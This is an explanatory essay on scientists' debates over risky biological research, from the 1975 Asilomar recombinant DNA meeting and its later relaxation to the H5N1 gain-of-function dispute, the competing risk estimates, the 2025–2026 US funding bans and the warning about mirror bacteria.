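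Brenner promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in addition to sealing the laboratory itself. Researchers eager to resume work and those afraid of an escape could both accept this. A group of specialists in bacterial viruses designed a potentially safer carrier overnight.

Fear of outsiders also pushed the participants towards agreement. On the third evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, told them about negligence and about strict liability, under which someone can owe damages without having been careless. He also suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have final say over their research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". The same fear had led Lederberg to oppose written recommendations, which he thought might themselves become law.

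On the last morning, the participants overwhelmingly approved Brenner's formula: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, voted against the statement as a whole. The agreement was weaker than the vote count suggests. The lunch bell had already rung, and Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Anderson voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

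An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. In July 1976 the NIH published full guidelines, which banned some experiments and required stronger containment for those estimated to be more hazardous. Companies that used no federal money did not have to follow them.

### How the concern faded

Public alarm grew after the scientists had agreed to resume. Scientists spoke on both sides at a 1976 city council hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Singer and the biologist Mark Ptashne defended the research, while Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard criticised it, according to the National Library of Medicine. The council halted the riskier experiments for several months before allowing them under local rules. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation around Boston helped the biotechnology industry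 rather than hindering research.

Concern among biologists was already falling. In 1974 Curtiss had wanted tighter limits than Berg's committee did. He had since built a weakened strain of *E. coli* that needed chemicals not available in the human gut, and by 1977 he had told the NIH that he no longer thought foreign DNA in the approved laboratory strains endangered people. His was one of the clearest changes of mind in the dispute.

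Experts on infectious disease who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 similarly concluded that adding one foreign gene to K-12 was unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. K-12 came from a patient in the 1920s, and after decades in laboratories it was poorly suited to life in the gut. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to colonise people, damage them and spread to others, which takes many genes working together. Fredrickson notes that the plasmid group had included similar reasoning in its report to Asilomar, but the participants had too little time to absorb it. Part of the reassurance therefore came from thinking longer about old evidence and asking people who knew more about disease.

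To test the danger directly, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, virologists at the NIH, led experiments that put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that ate the living bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. In related tests, some forms of the recombinant DNA caused infections when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself. Supporters of the research stressed how small the danger was, while critics pointed out that it was not zero.

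Another discovery made animal genes seem less dangerous in bacteria. Biologists found in 1977 that many animal genes contain interruptions, now called introns. Animal cells cut the introns out before making a protein, but bacteria lack the machinery to do so. Most animal genes would therefore produce nothing useful or harmful in *E. coli* without further engineering. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978.

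Commercial interest grew over the same years. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Several groups raced to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 a UCSF team used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the resulting bacteria for a time after discovering the breach, then destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

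The rules still affected what companies did. Cloning natural human DNA required one of the most secure kinds of laboratory, so Boyer had chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. Genentech and its partners used the gene to produce insulin in September 1978, a few months before the NIH relaxed its rules.

### Evidence or interests?

The organisers themselves say that scientists acted prudently when they knew little and relaxed as they learned more. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, point to millions of experiments over twenty years without a documented hazard to public health. They also praise the guidelines for starting strict and allowing "timely relaxation" as knowledge grew.

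That safety record suggests that the sceptics of 1975 were right about the danger, but it can't explain why the rules changed in 1978, because nobody had seen it yet. Fredrickson similarly argues that anyone judging Asilomar should ignore both the benefits that followed and the fact that the hazards never appeared.

Susan Wright, a historian of science, offers a more political explanation in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that much scientific uncertainty remained when governments loosened their controls, and that the interests of scientists and industry influenced how officials dealt with it. The Falmouth meeting is an important example. It reached a reassuring conclusion about the risk of K-12 causing an epidemic, but did not settle whether an individual laboratory worker might fall ill or whether other host bacteria were as safe. Opponents of regulation could still cite the conclusion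 as a general verdict while Congress was considering laws on the research. Cohen, who was named on the Stanford patent application, campaigned against such laws.

Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) puts more weight on who took part and who set the limits of the discussion. Fredrickson summarises Krimsky's complaints, including the choice of participants, unclear decision-making and the control of dissent. Krimsky suggests that the meeting might have been calmer about K-12 if the organisers had invited more specialists in infectious disease, so critics of the process were not always asking for more alarm.

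The Falmouth meeting, the discovery of introns and Genentech's insulin all came before the NIH relaxed its rules, so the order of events does not show which of these explanations is right. But commercial interest is a poor explanation for why the scientists became less concerned in the first place. Stanford had applied for its patent before Asilomar, and strict rules followed anyway. And Curtiss changed his mind while he was working out how to make the experiments safer.

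Interests better explain how quickly the reassurance spread and how broadly people applied it. If the mice had developed tumours, the NIH would hardly have relaxed its rules in 1978, however much money was at stake. If the results had been the same but there had been no race to make insulin and no bills in Congress, it might have waited longer and asked for tests of more hazards. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the surviving evidence does not show how much each contributed.

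### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. He called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with weapons. The plasmid group wanted the final statement to call for an international treaty against building altered microorganisms for military use. The organisers left this call out, and Baltimore explained that opinion was split over whether it raised a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry. Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to apply recombinant DNA to weapons.

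The public had little say either. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public could take part. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. Nobody from the group attended, although Berg had invited at least one member. The organisers had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, who taught the MIT class that influenced Mertz, but he proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him.

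Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, said later in 1975 that the wider social and ethical implications had not been explicitly considered at the Asilomar meeting, according to Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified food, wrote that Asilomar focused on "the means, not the ends".

Berg and Singer reply that the choice was deliberate, because the participants had only a few days, public health was the urgent problem, and engineering people was too speculative to be worth discussing yet. They add that the effort to inform the public helped build support for a measured approach and avoided restrictive national laws. Even Krimsky accepts that a more open process might have led to a loss of control over the issues.

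This defence is stronger for human genetic engineering, which was far off in 1975, than for weapons, which the organisers considered a serious danger. A statement about weapons might have achieved little, since the Soviet programme continued in secret despite the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. But because the organisers left weapons out, most of the people who best understood the technology never had to take a position on them.

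The narrow agenda also helps explain why concern fell so fast. Researchers can test whether K-12 survives in the gut or whether a virus infects mice, and if the answer is no, they have reason to worry less. No such test could have answered Mertz's question about who should decide what research is for. If the meeting had made her question central, the results from Falmouth would have done much less to end the dispute.

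### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for a conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". To avoid some of the old criticisms, the organisers invited social scientists, artists and campaigners as well as biologists, and included many people early in their careers. According to GMWatch, one young participant had the impression that most attendees still effectively worked in biotechnology.

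Participants spent the three months after the meeting drafting and revising 27 "entreaties" rather than a single statement, as Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes. Each needed support from only 10% of attendees to be published, so publication does not show that most of them agreed with it. One entreaty condemns biological weapons, the subject that Baltimore had ruled out. Another proposes ways to assess the hazards of releasing engineered organisms into the environment, whereas the scientists of 1975 had mostly discussed keeping them in the laboratory.

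Another entreaty, on AI tools for biology, suggests safeguards within the tools, better screening of synthetic DNA orders, and tiers of access to AI models, based on the safety levels of biology laboratories. The participants had an example of such protection failing. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had left viruses known to infect people out of its training data, but within a month of its publication a user had put the data back and shared the altered model online.

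During the conference, civil society groups, scientists and academics published an open statement that challenged its democratic legitimacy and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). Imperiale, who helped lead the conference's work on AI and biotechnology, has also come to believe that researchers should not be the only people with a say. He told Michigan Public that the tools for altering genes are now so cheap and widespread that another meeting like the one in 1975 is hard to imagine, and that the stakes are "a lot higher today".

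## Why did gain-of-function research divide virologists and epidemiologists?

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory in Rotterdam had made a deadly bird flu virus contagious between ferrets. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new abilities. Scientists are still arguing about experiments like Fouchier's 15 years later, whereas most of the fear about recombinant DNA passed within five years of Asilomar. In the best-documented exchange, the two sides started from the same accident records, so ignorance of the facts is a poor explanation for their disagreement.

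### The ferret experiments

The virus, H5N1, had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, wanted to know whether that could change. They worked separately and tested altered viruses on ferrets, which many flu researchers consider the best animal substitute for people. Each team produced a virus that spread between the animals through the air. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that both teams had US government funding.

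According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the mutations in Fouchier's virus all existed in wild strains already, but no single strain had all of them. A supporter could conclude that such a virus might arise naturally anyway, so health agencies needed to know what to look for. A critic could reply that a laboratory had created a virus that had not yet arisen in nature.

The first quarrel was over whether to publish the two papers in full. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against it. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the board feared the details would help someone build a weapon. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, voting to publish Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 to 6. Both came out that year.

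In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they did not lift until 2013, after governments had tightened the safety rules. They said they needed time to explain the benefits of the research and its safety measures. Paul Berg and his colleagues had taken a similar step in 1974, but Berg had stopped because he could not be sure his experiment was safe.

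In December 2013, more than 50 researchers, including Ian Lipkin, an infectious disease specialist at Columbia University, asked the European Commission to formally evaluate the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, according to Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*. By then the debate was mainly about accidents rather than weapons. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories disclosed mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu, and Kawaoka's laboratory published work on a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic.

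That October the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause voluntarily. The NIH identified 18 of its projects that might be affected. Surveillance and vaccine programmes could continue.

The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. If a project was likely to create or use a pathogen that had been made more dangerous and might cause a pandemic, a panel from the wider health department had to weigh the project's risks and benefits before the NIH could fund it. The rules exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

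### Who signed the two statements

Two groups of scientists issued rival statements a few weeks apart in the summer of 2014. The Cambridge Working Group (2014) wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in US laboratories, and that accidents with newly created "potential pandemic pathogens" raised "grave new concerns". It wanted a longer halt and a proper risk assessment. But very few incidents infected anyone. US laboratories reported only 11 infections from 2004 to 2010.

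The other group, Scientists for Science, said it was "confident" that research on dangerous pathogens could be safe and called it essential for understanding disease. It added that the benefits are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes them hard to weigh against the risks. Fouchier and Kawaoka were among its first 36 signatories, according to *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

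Sociologists have tested part of the impression these names give, that virologists defended their own work while epidemiologists attacked it. Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, matched the 378 signatories of the two statements with 19,257 of their publications. They used the papers to identify each person's specialities and past collaborators, then modelled which statement the person signed.

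| | Cambridge Working Group | Scientists for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Extend the halt and assess the risks | Continue under the existing rules |
| Specialities more common among signatories | Public health, evolutionary genetics, HIV vaccines and drugs, social aspects of health care | Virology, immunology, cellular biochemistry |
| Better predictor when the model includes both | Which statement their collaborators signed | Their own speciality |

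Opinion did divide by discipline, but not simply between virologists and epidemiologists. Immunologists tended to side with the virologists, and the critics came from a mixture of fields. Speciality did little to predict who was a critic once the model included collaborators. It was a better predictor of who was a supporter, and including it in the model removed most of the apparent influence of collaborators on support.

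Edelmann and colleagues suggest that supporters knew the laboratory safety measures better and so trusted them more, while critics shared a general concern about epidemics and recruited one another. This fits badly with MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people who make a technology know its faults and remain uncertain about it. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who were as close to the work as anyone, signed a statement of confidence.

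The study gives weaker evidence about what caused these positions. People choose collaborators who think as they do, so a signatory might have held the same opinion without any influence from colleagues. The study also covers only signatories, so it may miss virologists who had private doubts but signed neither statement.

Scientists' dependence on the research is harder to measure than their discipline. Edelmann and colleagues write that the vast majority of participants had no direct interest in gain-of-function work, so fear of losing a grant cannot explain most of the signatures. But their models did not include funding. A virologist who had never altered a flu virus might still have worried that new rules would spread to ordinary virology, much as microbiologists at Asilomar had resented restrictions written by outsiders. Nobody appears to have measured how much that worry mattered.

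### How many people might an accident kill?

In December 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a biosecurity centre in Baltimore, estimated the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied three quantities: the chance that someone in the laboratory catches the virus, the chance that the infection then spreads out of control, and the number of people it would kill.

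For the chance of infection, they used US records on dangerous pathogens. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, where one laboratory working for one year counts as one laboratory-year:

4 ÷ 2,044 ≈ 0.2% per laboratory per year

For the chance of spread, published models of a contagious flu virus gave anything from 5% to 60%. The chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year is then:

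0.2% × 5% = 0.01% at the low end

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1% at the high end

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about seven billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% of the people it infected, if it had become much milder, and 60%, if it stayed as deadly as H5N1 seemed to be. The deaths would be:

7 billion × 24% × 1% ≈ 17 million at the low end

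7 billion × 38% × 60% ≈ 1.6 billion at the high end

Their article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion instead. The 2 million is probably a slip for 20 million, because only the larger number fits their final result:

0.01% × 20 million = 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year

0.1% × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year

These figures are averages, and they are large only because a pandemic would do so much harm. Even at the high end, a laboratory would get through 999 years in 1,000 without starting one.

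Records from one US government institute suggested a higher risk. Its staff had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby also listed reasons their figures might be too high. For example, most such work takes place in laboratories with extra protection, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people.

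### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Starting from the same US records, he calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, which is several times the age of the Earth.

He noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He therefore put the rate for viruses at less than one in 70,000 worker-years, and then reduced it for each precaution in his laboratory:

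- He divided by 10 for airtight cabinets, training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs.
- He multiplied by 0.35 because his staff were vaccinated and flu vaccine prevents about 65% of infections.
- He multiplied by 0.2 because prompt treatment with an antiviral drug prevents about 80%.

With ten people working there, this comes to less than one infection in a million years.

Fouchier accepted 5% to 60% as the chance that an ordinary pandemic virus would spread, but he reduced it further. He divided by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would release less virus, by another 100 because the worker would be in quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than people. This lowered the upper estimate from 60% to 0.003%.

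| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory per year | 0.2% | Under 0.0001% |
| Chance that it spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| High estimate for both together | Once in about 800 years | Once in 33 billion years |

The two high estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Their figures for the chance of infection differ by a factor of 2,000, and those for the chance of spread by a factor of 20,000. Nearly all of the difference in the chance of spread comes from the two divisions by 100.

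The shared accident records account for very little of the gap. Counting no viral infections instead of four infections of any kind, and ten workers instead of the average laboratory's 34, changes the result by a factor of about 14. The remaining factor of roughly three million comes from Fouchier's judgment of how well his precautions would work and how poorly the virus would spread. He acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for the individual precautions, and he called his factor of 10 an assumption that he thought was conservative.

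Lipsitch and Inglesby disagreed in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), calling both the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought clinical data supported a reduction in infectiousness of about five to eight times from vaccination and treatment together, not 100. They also argued that a record of no viral infections was weak evidence of safety. By a standard rule of thumb, if no infections occur in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is close to the 0.2% they had started with.

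Their most important objection is that the precautions can all fail together. Quarantine and prompt treatment work only if somebody notices the exposure. Suppose these measures cut the chance of spread by a factor of 10,000 when staff notice an infection, but staff miss one infection in ten. The missed infections spread as easily as before, so the overall reduction is only about tenfold. In all three accidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently disclosed, staff had sent out dangerous material because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know what it contained. Airtight cabinets in the laboratory that sends such material do not protect people who open it in another laboratory.

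The two sides were also estimating slightly different risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk from a typical high-containment laboratory, while Fouchier estimated the risk from his own, which was probably much safer. His figure would be a poor basis for a rule that also covers less careful laboratories. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure was probably too high for Fouchier's laboratory, and they accepted that impartial assessors should give him some credit for his precautions.

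Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and a US agency funded his work on flu transmission, and that he held a patent in the field. These interests are a reason to check his assumptions, as they would be in a company-funded drug trial, but they are not evidence that the assumptions are wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby were not neutral either, since they presented their estimate in an article defending the moratorium.

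The US government commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated that accidents in this kind of research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. This estimate covers all the relevant US laboratories, so the risk from each one would be lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby had suggested. But even 0.002% is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's high estimate for his laboratory, a difference too large to be explained by any plausible number of laboratories.

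### What the experiments were worth

Scientists who agreed on the risk could still disagree about whether to take it. Fouchier pointed out that a flu pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, since natural ones had occurred about every 30 years. That is true, but it supports the experiments only if they help to prevent natural pandemics or make them less deadly.

One pandemic every 30 years is a chance of about 3.3% a year. If a laboratory's findings reduced that chance by a hundredth, it would fall by 0.033 percentage points. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the risk of a laboratory causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% a year, so a person could accept their estimate and still think the research's benefits roughly equalled its risks, provided natural and laboratory-caused pandemics were equally deadly.

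Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the benefit of gain-of-function research was much smaller than its supporters claimed. Nobody had identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began. The strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation that flu researchers treated as a warning sign, so searching for that mutation could have led them to the wrong viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby also compared the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as surveillance or better vaccines. They argued that any research can have unexpected benefits, so the hope of such benefits doesn't justify choosing the most dangerous kind.

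Flu specialists at the CDC disagreed. They said that mutations identified in the ferret studies had helped them recognise the threat from H7N9, another bird flu, and decide when to send teams to Cambodia. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the CDC's use of the information does not show that it led to better decisions.

In 2011 Fouchier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 he was arguing that it would probably spread less well among people because it had adapted to ferrets. That would make it safer, but also a worse guide to which wild viruses might start a human pandemic. Fouchier replied that ferrets can still teach researchers how airborne transmission works, just as mice teach them about immunology. That is a reasonable defence of basic science, but understanding transmission is a more modest benefit than early warning of a pandemic.

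### COVID-19 and the funding ban

According to the editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, the argument over gain-of-function research had never ended, and COVID-19 reignited it. Some people suspected that researchers had engineered the virus, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals. Finding the virus's origin would settle only part of the older dispute. The ferret experiments would be no safer if the virus came from animals. If it came from a laboratory, critics would have a terrible example of an infection spreading out of control, but one case would not show how often that happens.

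Scientists again organised on both sides. In 2022, 34 people signed a letter asking the US government to extend its review rules to more pathogens. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Inglesby directs, published the letter. The following January, more than 150 experts defended virology in a commentary, described in The Microbiologist's *Virologists call for ‘rational discourse’ on gain of function research*. Nobody seems to have analysed these signatories as Edelmann and colleagues did those of 2014, so it is unclear whether the pandemic changed many scientists' minds or mostly prompted both camps to restate their views.

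It had a clearer effect on politicians. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research until the government had a new policy. The NIH and other agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results, which include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers any biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus. An independent body will review borderline projects. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work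 could lose their grants and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they issue it and set up the review body. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* had reported a planned start in mid-November. Privately funded research is still legal, though the government plans to look for ways to control it.

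The ban has divided scientists somewhat differently from the 2014 statements. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to scare people away from all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

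The wording worries them because it might ban research on diseases that are unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Tuberculosis, for example, spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, but the ban might cover a laboratory that makes the bacteria resistant to a drug to learn how resistance develops. A scientist can therefore think the ferret experiments were reckless and still oppose the rules that now forbid them.

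### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Many biological molecules can exist in either of two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one of them, and a mirror organism would use the other.

Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Inglesby co-wrote the paper with others including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had worked towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

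| | Flu viruses that spread between ferrets | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Money | US government grants, with up to 18 NIH projects affected by the 2014 pause | Early grants, but no large programme to build one |
| Careers | Established laboratories that specialised in flu transmission | Few researchers, who could continue with related work |
| Stage | The viruses existed before the public dispute began | Probably at least a decade away |
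| Who raised the alarm | Mostly scientists who did not do the experiments | People who had pursued the goal, together with outside specialists |

The early stage of mirror-bacteria research probably made the biggest difference, partly because less money and fewer careers depended on it. Adamala gave up an ambition, but she could keep working on synthetic cells made from ordinary molecules. Fouchier would have had to abandon about a decade of transmission studies and the special facilities he used for them if he had stopped permanently. The early stage also changed the argument, because flu researchers could point to years of work without a recorded infection, while nobody had any experience of containing mirror bacteria.

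The researchers who gave up mirror life also lost less scientifically than flu researchers would have lost by giving up the ferret experiments. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without making a living mirror cell, and the scientists who warned against mirror life did not oppose that work. Supporters of the ferret experiments argued that nothing else could prove H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals.

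Some of the people asking for restraint had wanted to build a mirror cell themselves, which probably also helped. A synthetic biologist could hardly dismiss Adamala as an outsider who did not understand the work, the way virologists could dismiss an epidemiologist. But all these differences would have made restraint easier in the mirror-life case, so we cannot tell from two cases how much each one mattered. Restraint is also possible when money and careers are at stake, since Fouchier and Kawaoka had both at stake and still stopped for about a year.

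The agreement over mirror life may also be less widespread than it looks. The 38 authors chose to sign the same article, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other synthetic biologists think. The funding ban in the US policy of July 2026 covers mirror organisms, and Huxiu reports that scientists are divided over including them.
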